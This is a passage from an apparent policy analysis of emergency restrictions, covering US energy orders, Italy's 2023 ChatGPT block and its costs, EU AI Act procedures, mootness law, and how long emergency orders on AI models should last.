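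On October 26, the department asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had wrongly required it to defer to state decisions. West Virginia and 12 other states supported the request. Eighteen days later, with the request still pending, Wright issued the seventh order. The ruling had cancelled only the first order, and an appeals court's judgment usually does not take effect until the court has decided any rehearing request. The court denied the request, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Federal Court Denies DOE Rehearing on Campbell Coal Plant Order* (2026), published on December 7. Opponents of the later orders now have a strong precedent, but they may still need a separate ruling to end the seventh.

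The ruling also leaves open who should pay for obeying the orders. Nessel argues that charging customers is unlawful if the orders are unlawful, but Consumers Energy has a good claim that somebody should repay it. The Federal Power Act protects a company from liability for breaking environmental rules to comply with an order, even if a court later cancels the order, but it doesn't similarly guarantee that the company will recover its costs.

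### What an agency has to do to keep a restriction

The three agencies must do very different amounts of work to keep an emergency rule in force past its deadline. OSHA has to take public comments and write a permanent rule that can survive in court. The DEA has to open proceedings for a permanent ban, which require a scientific evaluation from HHS. The Energy Secretary can sign another order on much the same evidence. This difference probably explains what happened to these rules better than the length of the deadlines does, since the Energy Department, with a 90-day limit, had many more occasions to reconsider than OSHA or the DEA.

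The type of emergency also seems to affect whether an order is extended. The Congressional Research Service lists 15 heat waves for which the department issued orders, and the department extended its orders for only three of them, but it has extended its orders for all seven power plants whose retirement it has delayed since May 2025. Everyone can see when a heat wave has ended, whereas a worry about future supply has no obvious end, so an official can renew an order indefinitely. The danger from a capable AI model is more like the worry about supply.

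Courts acted much faster on the vaccine rule than on Campbell. The employers could go directly to an appeals court, whereas Michigan had to wait for the Energy Department to reconsider its order. The vaccine rule also affected 84 million workers and had enforcement dates only weeks away, which gave the judges a reason to hurry. A smaller group harmed by an equally doubtful order might have waited much longer.

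Two bills in Congress would change section 202(c). The Energy Bills Relief Act would apply the 90-day limit to every order, but Campbell's orders already had that limit. It would also require the emergency to exist already or be expected within six months. The No Big Fossil Bailouts on Your Power Bill Act would let the department delay a plant's retirement only if the grid operator asked for it and there was no other way to meet the emergency. MISO does not appear to have asked for any of the Campbell orders, so under that bill Wright probably could not have issued even the first one.

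## Italy's block on ChatGPT and the European Union's provisional measures

The US Energy Secretary can renew an emergency order by himself. The president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, can also issue an urgent order alone, but it lapses unless the authority's board ratifies it within 30 days. The president, Pasquale Stanzione, used this power against ChatGPT on March 30, 2023. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy the next day and restored it on April 28, after changing how it informed users and handled their data. Under the European Union's newer AI Act, by contrast, one country's restriction on an AI system stands if nobody objects in time, and the other member states then have to act too.

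### An order without a hearing

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI discovered that a fault in ChatGPT had let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, 2023). Ten days later, Stanzione ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Nobody had warned OpenAI or the public that an order might come.

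Stanzione relied on press reports and a check by the Garante. The Garante's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023) lists his grounds under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law:

- OpenAI gave no information to users or to other people whose data it had collected.
- It had no appropriate legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
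- ChatGPT's statements about people were not always accurate.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13, so children could receive unsuitable answers.

He did not mention the March 20 fault, although OpenAI later told a court that press reports about it had prompted the Garante to act. The order took effect on receipt, and disobeying it was punishable by up to two years in prison. OpenAI had 20 days to reply and, as a foreign company, 60 days to appeal to a court. It could read what it had allegedly done wrong, whereas Anthropic received only a legal conclusion from the US Commerce Department in June 2026.

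The order's case for urgency was much weaker. Carlo Blengino, in a mailing-list post that Benedetto (2023) quotes, complained that Stanzione had not explained why he could not wait for the board to meet. The criticism is fair, because ChatGPT had been public for four months and the board held a video call with OpenAI six days after the order. The best argument for hurry was probably that children were using the service every day, but that would be a better reason to demand an age check than to cut off every adult.

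OpenAI blocked access from Italy on March 31. Sam Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing what the user typed, so a limit on data processing amounted to a ban on the service. But the withdrawal did little about the complaint over training, because OpenAI had probably already trained its models on data about Italians, and people in other countries could still ask ChatGPT about them.

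### Ratification and nine conditions

On April 3, OpenAI offered to meet the Garante. They held a video call on April 5, after which OpenAI sent two letters with information and asked the Garante to lift the order. The Garante's board ratified the order on April 8. Without ratification, the order would have lost its effect from the day Stanzione signed it.

The board has only four members, including Stanzione, according to Il Foglio (2023), so ratification was a check by his colleagues, not by an independent body. That was still more review than Commerce's letter to Anthropic received. The deadline also meant that the board had to take a position when it had already heard from the company.

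On April 11 the board published nine conditions in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by April 30. It had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, and show the notice to users in Italy before they used the service. It had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and have false information about themselves corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased. It could no longer cite its contract with users to justify training on their data, and had to rely on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest", another legal basis in the GDPR. Users in Italy also had to state their age.

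The other two conditions required OpenAI to run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites by May 15 and to submit a plan for verifying ages by May 31. The board promised to suspend the order once OpenAI met the first seven conditions, since the urgency would then be gone, but it reserved the right to act again. DW reported the service's return on April 28, two days before the deadline for those seven conditions.

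Publishing the conditions probably made this correction faster, because OpenAI knew what would end the block and outsiders could check whether it had complied. However, the block seems to have been broader than necessary. The board imposed the conditions under a GDPR power to order a company to comply by a deadline, which does not require the company to stop its service first. The Garante could have started with such an order on March 30.

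Some of the original problems also remained when the block ended. ChatGPT still made false statements about people, and a child could get past the age check by typing a false date of birth. The board had evidently decided it could tolerate these problems while it investigated. The Garante's best reply is that OpenAI might have taken months to make the same changes if it had not lost a national market.

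### What the block cost

Italy suddenly lost access to ChatGPT while its neighbours kept it. Economists used this as a natural experiment, comparing changes in Italy with those in similar countries over the same period.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the block and four after it. Overall output did not change significantly, but Italian users became less likely to close "issues" (reported bugs and requests for improvement). On an average day about 1.4% of users closed one, and the block reduced that share by 0.45 percentage points.

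Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their work. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT's errors, which beginners find hard to spot, may have been slowing these users down. They also found a jump in Google searches for VPN services, which can hide a user's location, so some Italians probably kept using ChatGPT.

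Early estimates can be unreliable. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the first version of this research, came out while the block was still in force. It used a sample of about 8,000 professional users and reported that Italian output had fallen by around 50% in two working days and then recovered. The larger study that replaced it found no overall fall.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, the four weeks of the block and four weeks afterwards. It found that losing ChatGPT reduced Italian users' output by 6.4%, counting new projects, code changes and proposed changes. These users averaged about six such actions a week, so each lost roughly 0.4 a week. They also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages.

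In this study beginners lost the most output, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Both results may be right, because the beginners' early gain was already shrinking after two days. The longer study is a better guide to a four-week block, since many programming tasks take more than four days, although other causes are also more likely to affect results over a longer period. Both studies cover public projects on GitHub and so miss most work inside companies.

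Bertomeu and colleagues compared the share prices of 228 listed Italian companies with those of 228 matched companies elsewhere in Europe. During the block, Italian companies in the industries most exposed to AI did about 9% worse than expected from the matched companies' results. This gap seems too large to be explained by losing ChatGPT for four weeks. About half of it arose because exposed companies in the comparison group outperformed less exposed ones by 4.7%. The Italian companies' prices did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, so investors may have been reacting to the prospect of further regulation. The block had no significant effect on the Italian market as a whole.

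The evidence on financial analysts is more convincing because it compares analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Those in Italy were 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast during the block. A later version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), used software that detects AI-written text and found that analysts in Italy had been using AI less. Their forecasts also became less accurate.

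Jeremy Bertomeu argued in WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023) that the Garante should have done a cost-benefit analysis and consulted the public first. Requiring those steps would rule out almost any urgent action. These studies measure only the harm the block did, not how much it protected children or people's privacy, so they cannot show whether it did more good than harm.

### A fine annulled without a ruling on privacy

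The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned. In a decision dated November 2, 2024 and announced on December 20, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign across Italian media, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). The Garante found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, told people too little about the training and failed to check ages. It also found that the company had not reported the March 2023 breach to the Garante or run the information campaign required in April 2023.

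OpenAI sued, and in March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. The court annulled the decision on March 18, 2026. Its judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) depended on which country's regulator was in charge. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that handles personal data across several EU countries answers mainly to the regulator where it has its main EU office. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that office on February 15, 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had opened penalty proceedings.

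The Garante sent the Irish regulator its files on continuing violations but kept those on violations it considered complete. Judge Damiana Colla held that the Garante should have handed over the whole case because it had not yet made a final decision. She did not examine OpenAI's nine other arguments.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, said it overturned the substance of the Garante's decision. The full reasons, published in May, show that it did not. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga also stress that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed.

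The judgment does not imply that the 2023 block was unlawful. OpenAI had no lead regulator in the EU then, and the judge accepted that the Garante was entitled to open its proceedings in January 2024. OpenAI does not appear to have challenged the block itself. It negotiated, as Anthropic did three years later, so no court has decided whether the block was a mistake.

### The three-month limit in Article 66, and DeepSeek

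If the Garante wanted to act urgently against ChatGPT today, it would normally need Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets a national regulator bypass the lead regulator in exceptional circumstances. The measures can apply only in the regulator's own country and last no more than three months. The regulator must send its reasons to the other regulators concerned, the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of the national regulators. It cannot make its measure permanent on its own, but it can ask the Board for an urgent decision, which the Board must make within two weeks.

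The 2023 order had no such limit because there was no lead regulator to bypass. Stanzione used the GDPR's general power to restrict or ban data processing, and he set no end date. Oddly, a company with an EU office mostly deals with a single regulator and has a three-month limit on provisional measures, while a company without an EU office can face open-ended orders from every national regulator.

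In January 2025, the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, restricted the processing of Italian users' data by the two companies that run DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. People had downloaded the chatbot millions of times within days, according to the Garante (2026). The companies had told the regulator that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

OpenAI was able to restore its service within a month by accepting the Garante's conditions. A published list of conditions is much less useful when a company denies that the regulator has any authority over it. The Garante included its DeepSeek restriction in its July 2026 account of the previous year's work, but it is unclear whether the restriction is still in force.

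### The right to a hearing afterwards

Another set of EU rules covers products that may be dangerous. National market surveillance authorities enforce these rules, and since August 2, 2026 they have also been able to restrict AI systems under the AI Act. The authorities must follow Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance.

Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, send it to the company without delay and explain how to challenge it. The company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before the authority acts. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

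These rights would have helped Anthropic in June 2026. But Article 18 does not define "promptly" as a number of days, and the authority reviews its own decision.

### From a national ban to a decision by the Commission

The European Commission's *Article 79* gives the text of the AI Act's procedure for national restrictions. It works as follows:

1. An authority has good reason to think that an AI system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It evaluates whether the system complies with the AI Act.
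2. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Article 18 applies to this order.
3. If the company does not do enough, the authority takes provisional measures to ban or restrict the system in its own country. It notifies the Commission and the other member states without undue delay.
4. The Commission and the other states' authorities have three months to object, or 30 days if the authority says the company is engaged in a practice that the AI Act bans outright.
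5. If one of them objects, the Commission consults the authority and the company and decides whether the measure is justified. The European Commission's *Article 81* gives it six months from the notification, or 60 days for a banned practice.

If the Commission finds the measure justified, the other member states have to restrict the system too. If it finds the measure unjustified, the country that imposed it has to withdraw it.

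A company will therefore usually have some warning before a ban, but at the second step an authority can order an urgent withdrawal without first hearing the company. The notification to the other states has to include both the company's arguments and the authority's. A company cannot lodge an objection itself. It has to persuade the Commission or another country's authority to object, or sue in a national court. Article 79 does not suspend the national measure while an objection is considered, so a mistaken ban could last the full six months even if another country objected on the first day.

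### Where silence makes a restriction stand

If nobody objects within the three months or 30 days, the AI Act treats the national measure as justified. Authorities in the other countries must then take appropriate measures, such as withdrawing the system from their markets. Under the Italian and GDPR rules, by contrast, an emergency measure lapses if nobody acts to keep it in place.

| Measure | Who can impose it | What happens if nobody else acts |
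|---|---|---|
| Urgent order by the Garante's president | The president alone | It lapses within 30 days |
| Urgent measure under Article 66 of the GDPR | A national regulator other than the lead one | It ends within three months |
| Provisional measure under Article 79 of the AI Act | A national market surveillance authority | It stands, and other countries must also act |

A reasonable argument supports the AI Act's default. A dangerous system should not stay on sale in 26 countries just because their authorities have not yet acted, and by this stage one authority has already evaluated the system and given the company a chance to fix it. But silence may not mean agreement. An authority with few AI specialists may not read the file closely, and each authority may assume that another has checked it. A factual mistake in one country could then take a product off the market across the EU without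 a second evaluation.

Article 79 also deals poorly with restrictions that become outdated. The authority must tell the other states how long its measure will last, but there is no maximum. If the company fixes its system after the objection period ends, it has to persuade the authorities to lift their restrictions.

### What applies in December 2026

Articles 79 and 81 have applied since August 2, 2026, but authorities cannot yet enforce everything in the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments published on July 24 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), postponed many of the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems. The duties for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, now start on December 2, 2027 (AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*), and some others start in 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

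Until then, an authority cannot base a ban on a company's failure to meet the postponed duties. Article 80, which covers systems that a provider has wrongly classed as not high-risk, will also have little practical use. Authorities can already act against banned practices and enforce most of the transparency rules, such as those for systems that interact directly with people. The Omnibus added two prohibitions, which took effect on December 2, 2026. For now, the most serious cases will probably involve banned practices, for which other countries have only 30 days to notice a mistake.

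The Omnibus also moved oversight of some AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees AI. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* refers to high-risk systems under the Office's "exclusive competence". The Office, rather than a national authority, would presumably initiate any restriction on those systems.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

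Only the European Commission, not national authorities, can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, according to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a developer to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has identified, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

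The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with its request, whereas OpenAI could lawfully refuse the White House's request in June 2026. The developer also has the procedural rights in Article 18, including the right to be told the exact grounds and the right to a hearing, if necessary afterwards.

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission requests anything. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Anthropic and the Commerce Department reached a similar bargain in June 2026, but only after the models had gone offline.

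Article 93 does not limit how long a restriction can last, and the member states do not have to confirm it. A developer that thinks the Commission has made a mistake must persuade the Commission to change its mind or go to the EU's courts.

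## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Most of the restrictions covered so far eased or ended without a final court judgment. The table counts days from the date of each order, rule, announcement or limited release.

| Restriction and instrument | Days to first narrowing or pause | Days to reversal or final ruling | Who made the change | Reasons for the restriction published? | What remained |
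|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "is informed" letter (2026) | 14 | 18, withdrawn | Commerce | Legal conclusion only | Anthropic's promises on testing, early access and reporting |
| Anthropic, section 3252 designation (2026) | 23, injunction | 177, vacated | District court | In court filings | The Pentagon may choose other suppliers |
| Anthropic, section 4713 exclusion (2026) | None | 206, upheld | No change | In court filings | The whole exclusion |
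| GPT-5.6, White House request (2026) | None reported | 13, full release | OpenAI, after talks with officials | No | Unpublished changes by OpenAI |
| India, AI advisory (2024) | 3 | 14, replaced | IT ministry | Text, but no criteria for permission | Warnings to users and duties on content |
| AI Diffusion Rule, interim final rule (2025) | 118, enforcement dropped | 673, mostly repealed | BIS | Yes | A few provisions and a new rule on data centres |
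| Nvidia H20, licence requirement (2025) | 96, licences promised | Not reversed | US government | Only to Nvidia | Licences and a 15% payment |
| Chip-design software, "is informed" letters (2025) | None | About 40, withdrawn | BIS | No | Nothing reported |
| Affiliates of listed companies, interim final rule (2025) | 41, suspended | Not reversed | BIS | Yes | Automatic return on January 10, 2027 |
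| Vaccine-or-test rule, emergency standard (2021) | 1, temporary stay | 82, withdrawn | Supreme Court, then OSHA | Yes | Nothing |
| Kratom, planned temporary ban (2016) | None | 43, withdrawn before it began | DEA | Yes | A scientific evaluation |
| Campbell coal plant, emergency order (2025) | None | 476, first order vacated | Appeals court | Yes | Later orders |
| ChatGPT in Italy, urgent order (2023) | None | 29, service restored | The Garante | Yes | An information campaign and a plan for age checks |

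Both Pentagon rows start on March 3, when Hegseth signed the designation, four days after he announced it on social media.

These thirteen cases have unusually detailed public records and are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often emergency restrictions are mistaken or how long they typically last. Commerce does not publish its "is informed" letters, so outsiders cannot count the ones it never withdrew. Restrictions that remain in place also attract less attention. Changji Esquel was still on the Entity List after two years, and it is unclear whether Italy still restricts DeepSeek.

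### Officials usually moved before the courts

Officials eased or ended eight of the thirteen restrictions before any court had ruled against them, and OpenAI ended a ninth after talks with the government. In these nine cases, the first relief took between three days and almost four months. The three final court rulings took between 177 and 476 days.

Courts can act quickly when they grant temporary relief. Judge Lin blocked the section 3252 designation 17 days after Anthropic sued, less time than the Garante took to lift its block on ChatGPT or BIS took to withdraw its letters on chip-design software. Her injunction gave Anthropic most of the relief that the final judgment later confirmed.

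Publishing reasons does not seem to have determined how fast a restriction ended. The limits on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days and those on the two Anthropic models lasted 18, with almost no public explanation, while the Campbell order lasted its full term despite published reasons. Publication made more difference to what outsiders could check. Kratom's defenders could dispute each of the 15 deaths the DEA cited, but nobody outside the talks can tell whether OpenAI's changes to GPT-5.6 fixed anything.

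The speed of correction may depend more on who was losing money. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia could each talk to senior officials about a large and immediate loss, and China could offer minerals in exchange for relief. Electricity customers across several states each paid a little of the cost of keeping Campbell open. This is only a hypothesis, since thirteen hand-picked cases could fit several other explanations.

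### Terms that no court reviewed

A company that has negotiated its way out of a restriction has little reason to challenge the terms. Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a payment calculated as a share of export revenue looks much like one. But Nvidia wanted the sales, and a competitor or taxpayer might struggle to prove in court that the payment injured them.

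Anthropic's promise of early government access to its future models raises a similar concern. The President's June 2 order does not authorise mandatory preclearance of new models. Early access gives the government part of what preclearance would provide, and Anthropic made the promise while two of its products were under an emergency order. The promise may still be good policy, but without a formal condition in a rule or licence, a judge has nothing to compare with the powers Congress granted.

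The Garante did better in this respect because it published its conditions. OpenAI chose to comply with them, but it could have shown a court which ones it objected to.

### Customers had little say

Anthropic and the government negotiated over Fable 5, although Anthropic's customers had lost the product too. TechSpot reports that the model had been available for only three days that June, and that Legion said each further day without it was reducing the company's ability to survive. Anthropic's interests differed slightly from those of its customers, who have to put up with the new classifier's interruptions.

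The Pentagon's measures against Anthropic also reached other businesses. According to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told Judge Lin that contractors had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude. Some needed to redesign what they sold to the government to keep their Pentagon contracts. Withdrawing a restriction does not automatically undo these changes, because a contractor that has paid to switch suppliers may not pay again to switch back.

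These businesses could at least tell the judges about their losses. The D.C. Circuit accepted briefs from technology trade associations, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians, but rejected a one-page brief from an individual. Outsiders who file briefs, however, cannot settle the case, appeal the result or keep the case going after the main parties stop. Kratom users had more influence because the DEA announced its plan a month before the ban could start. Customers' remedies are a question for the design of review and appeal.

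### Why the outcome does not show who was right

The reversals in these three cases are not good evidence that the danger was imaginary. The Supreme Court stopped the vaccine-or-test rule over OSHA's authority, not its estimate of deaths. After a court blocked OSHA's asbestos limit, the agency eventually adopted a stricter one. BIS withdrew its letters on chip-design software as part of a trade arrangement.

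A restriction's survival in court is equally hard to interpret. After the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion, a Pentagon spokesman said that the ruling "completely validates the Department's position", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The court held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", and that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. That holding is narrower than the spokesman's claim, because an official can stay within the law and still weigh those risks badly.

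Some restrictions also stay in force because nobody can get a ruling in time. The first Campbell order ran its full 90 days, and the court found it unlawful more than a year later. Anyone who judged the order only by whether it stayed in force would have counted it as sound.

Tests of the original claim are better evidence than the date on which a restriction ended. Anthropic's experiments with weaker models and its proof that it could not switch off a deployed Claude both addressed what officials had said, so they are more informative than the end date even though Anthropic had an interest in the results.

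### Why a quick withdrawal can leave the law undecided

The Constitution lets federal courts decide only actual "cases" and "controversies", so a challenger must have something to gain from a ruling throughout the lawsuit, including any appeal. The Federal Circuit (2026), an appeals court that hears many disputes over government contracts, repeated in July that "a concrete interest, however small" is enough. It found that Pernix Federal had no such interest left in a dispute over building a US consulate in Adana, Turkey, because the State Department had officially told the Turkish government that the project was over.

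When an agency withdraws an emergency order, the company it restricted may be in the same position, because it sued to stop an order that is no longer in effect. A claim for damages for its past losses would usually keep the case from becoming moot, but the APA does not allow damages.

In an older dispute, the arms company U.S. Ordnance sued the State Department over its policy of refusing the company export licences. After the company appealed from the district court, the department wrote on April 6, 2007, that it would not begin a formal enforcement case, would end the policy in 14 days, and would resume deciding each application on its merits.

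Four weeks after that letter, the D.C. Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007) as moot. U.S. Ordnance agreed that the department had resolved the immediate problem. It still wanted to know whether the APA applies when the department refuses an arms export licence, but the judges said they could not decide that without a live dispute.

The court also vacated the district court's judgment, with the support of both sides. Courts do this so that a party is not bound by a ruling it can no longer appeal. U.S. Ordnance had brought the appeal, so it probably lost little. But the next exporter had no appeals court ruling or standing district court judgment to rely on.

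An agency cannot always erase a defeat by withdrawing its order afterwards. In *U.S. Bancorp v. Bonner Mall* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a party that loses and then voluntarily ends the dispute is usually not entitled to have the judgment vacated. An agency that wants to avoid an unfavourable precedent is therefore better off withdrawing its order before the first court rules.

#### When the government stops by choice

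When a defendant voluntarily stops the disputed conduct, courts dismiss the case on that ground only if the defendant shows that the conduct cannot "reasonably be expected to recur". Without this rule, an agency could withdraw an order, have the lawsuit dismissed and then issue the order again.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied this test to a national security measure in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that the government had put him on the No Fly List without proper notice or a way to contest it, partly because of his religion. According to his complaint, FBI agents offered to help get him off the list if he informed on members of his mosque. In 2016, after he had sued, the government removed him from the list without explaining why. An official later declared that the government would not relist him "based on the currently available information".

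All nine justices held that the declaration was not enough, because it covered only what Fikre had already done, and he might attend the same mosque again or refuse another request to inform. The government also pointed out that he had been off the list for years and had presumably been practising his religion freely. The Court answered that guesses about what Fikre would do could not replace an assurance about what the government would do. The burden was on the government, and it was no lower because the case involved national security.

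The ruling does not require the government to admit that it was wrong, and the government can still end the case with better evidence about what it will do. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, added that it need not always disclose classified information to do so. Fikre had been off the list for eight years by then, and he had won only the right to continue his lawsuit.

*Fikre* makes the outcome in *U.S. Ordnance* look somewhat less secure. In 2007 the judges noted that the company had "pointed to nothing" suggesting the State Department would repeat its actions, but the Supreme Court has since stressed that the government has to prove it will not. Still, the company had a firmer assurance than Fikre did, because the department had ended a policy that rested on particular draft charges and had decided not to pursue them.

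Other judges have been reluctant to assume that a dropped policy is gone for good. Law360's *Judge Questions Whether 'Lawfare' Fund Fight Is Really Moot* reports that a federal judge in Virginia seemed unlikely to dismiss a challenge to a fund the Trump administration had dropped, because officials might revive the fund in another form.

#### When an order is too short to litigate

A second exception applies if the challenger shows that this type of action ends too soon to be fully litigated and that the same challenger can reasonably expect to face it again. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court treated two years as too short to complete review of a government contract award.

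The Campbell orders fit the exception well, as the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the first one shows. The June letter to Anthropic is a harder case because it applied "until further notice". It ended after 18 days only because Commerce withdrew it, and courts generally ask whether that kind of action is short by nature. A fixed end date can therefore make an order easier to review after it ends.

#### What Legion could have argued

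Legion dropped its lawsuit once Fable 5 came back, so no judge had to decide whether the case was moot. If the suit had continued, Legion would have had a respectable argument under *Fikre* that it was not moot, because neither Lutnick's announcement of the withdrawal nor Kessler's later testimony ruled out another order.

Commerce could have replied that the letter concerned one flaw in two named models and that Anthropic had fixed it, much as the State Department had closed the matter of the draft charges in 2007. Legion would also have needed to show that a future order was likely to affect Legion itself. Even if it had persuaded the judge that the case was not moot, courts review export controls very narrowly. A small company that has its software back has little reason to pay lawyers to pursue such a case.

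Legion raised the question of whether using a model over the internet is an export, which still affects many other businesses. Mayer Brown warned in June that any company offering AI-driven cloud products could face the same treatment if BIS extended the letter's reasoning. Commerce could settle the question without a court by stating publicly whether it still stands by that reasoning.

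## Expiry and renewal: how long an emergency order should last

Lutnick's June letter restricted Anthropic's models "until further notice", so the restriction would have continued until someone at the Commerce Department acted. An expiry clause would have ended it by default. A workable design would give an emergency order on an AI model three weeks and allow two 30-day renewals, each requiring a new written finding and a different signature. After the second renewal, the agency would have to propose an ordinary rule or let the restriction end. These proposed lengths are based on a small number of cases, and others could be just as reasonable.

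### When an order stops being worth its cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restriction on an AI model costs businesses and users $20 million a day and, if the hazard is real, prevents $400 million of damage a day. The restriction is worth keeping while the chance that the hazard is real exceeds 5%, because 5% of $400 million is $20 million.

On the first day, officials estimate a 10% chance that the hazard is real. The expected damage is $40 million a day, twice the cost of the restriction, so the order is justified even though there is a 90% chance that it is a false alarm.

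The agency then runs a test that finds no danger in 90% of false alarms and in 20% of real hazards. Out of 1,000 orders like this one, 100 would concern real hazards and 900 would be false alarms. The test would find no danger in 20 of the real cases and 810 of the false ones. After a clean result, the chance that the hazard is real is therefore 20 out of 830, or about 2.4%. The expected damage has fallen to less than $10 million a day, so the order should end. If the test had found danger, the chance would have risen to 47%, and renewal would have been easy to justify.

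Keeping every such order in force would cost $20 million a day on average. Following the test would cost $11.4 million, counting both the restrictions that stay and the damage from hazards the test misses. Each day of delay in testing therefore wastes about $8.6 million, which is a good reason to set an early deadline for a result.

One clean test is not always enough to justify lifting an order. If officials had first put the chance at 30%, the same result would have left it at almost 9%, and they should have kept the order until a second test.

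This model's most important omission is irreversible harm. It assumes that officials who lift an order by mistake can stop the damage by restoring it, but they cannot if thousands of people have downloaded the AI model's weights. Suppose a mistaken release would cause $50 billion of damage. At a 2.4% chance of a mistake, the expected loss is $1.2 billion, which equals the cost of 60 days of the restriction. A second test that took two weeks would cost $280 million and catch four in five of the remaining real hazards, so it would probably be worth the wait. This holds only if the second test can detect the kinds of hazard that the first one misses.

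The calculation also assumes the restriction works completely. If attackers could still do half the damage with other models, the break-even chance would double to 10%, and the case for and against the order would have been evenly balanced from the start. This is why Anthropic's comparisons with weaker models mattered in June. Officials will seldom know these numbers precisely, and the people a restriction burdens are often not the people it protects. But an official who has to write down a rough probability in June and another in July will find it harder to ignore a clean test.

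Finally, an agency can narrow an order instead of ending it. If limiting the model to vetted organisations cost only $5 million a day and still prevented 90% of the damage, the narrower order would be worth keeping if the chance of that damage were above 1.4%. After the clean test, it would be better than either the full restriction or no restriction.

### Research on temporary laws

Alexander Hamilton defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding because it would make legislators regularly reconsider the army and vote on it in public. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, develops this into a general argument. Deciding again with better information reduces the harm from mistakes when the first decision may well be wrong, but if that decision is probably right, reconsidering it mostly adds work and gives opponents another chance to end a good policy.

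Gersen thinks temporary laws especially suit newly recognised risks, because people tend to overestimate dangers that are recent and vivid. A temporary law lets the government act during the alarm and postpone long-term commitments until the alarm has faded. But Gersen also notes that people may have been underestimating the risk before, in which case their alarm is a useful correction.

Gersen also argues that a company has less reason to mislead officials who will decide again soon, because they can hold its earlier claims against it. If the government makes a single permanent decision, a company that misled it may never face consequences. This argument fits AI developers well, since they know much more about their models than officials do.

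It is less clear that people use the second decision well. Congress permanently extended a hiring tax credit despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring, but let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire. It renewed most of the expiring parts of the Patriot Act in 2006 after an intense debate, but let a ban on certain assault weapons lapse. Gersen concludes that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination is the norm, but acknowledges that the evidence is anecdotal. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, argues that expiry dates tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they harm the legislative process.

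*Snoozing Democracy* (Kouroutakis and Ranchordás, 2016) examines sunset clauses in emergencies. *The Virtues of Sunset Clauses* (Kouroutakis, 2020) compares such a clause to an alarm clock that gives an inactive authority a reason to act. The comparison also fits because an expiry date, like an alarm, can be postponed. After many countries put expiry dates in their COVID-19 laws, the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that works with parliaments, said that reviews before renewal are central to whether these dates have any effect.

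Most of this research is about legislatures, which need a majority to renew a law. An official can renew an order with a signature, so routine renewal is probably a bigger risk for emergency orders than for statutes.

### Yearly renewals under the National Emergencies Act

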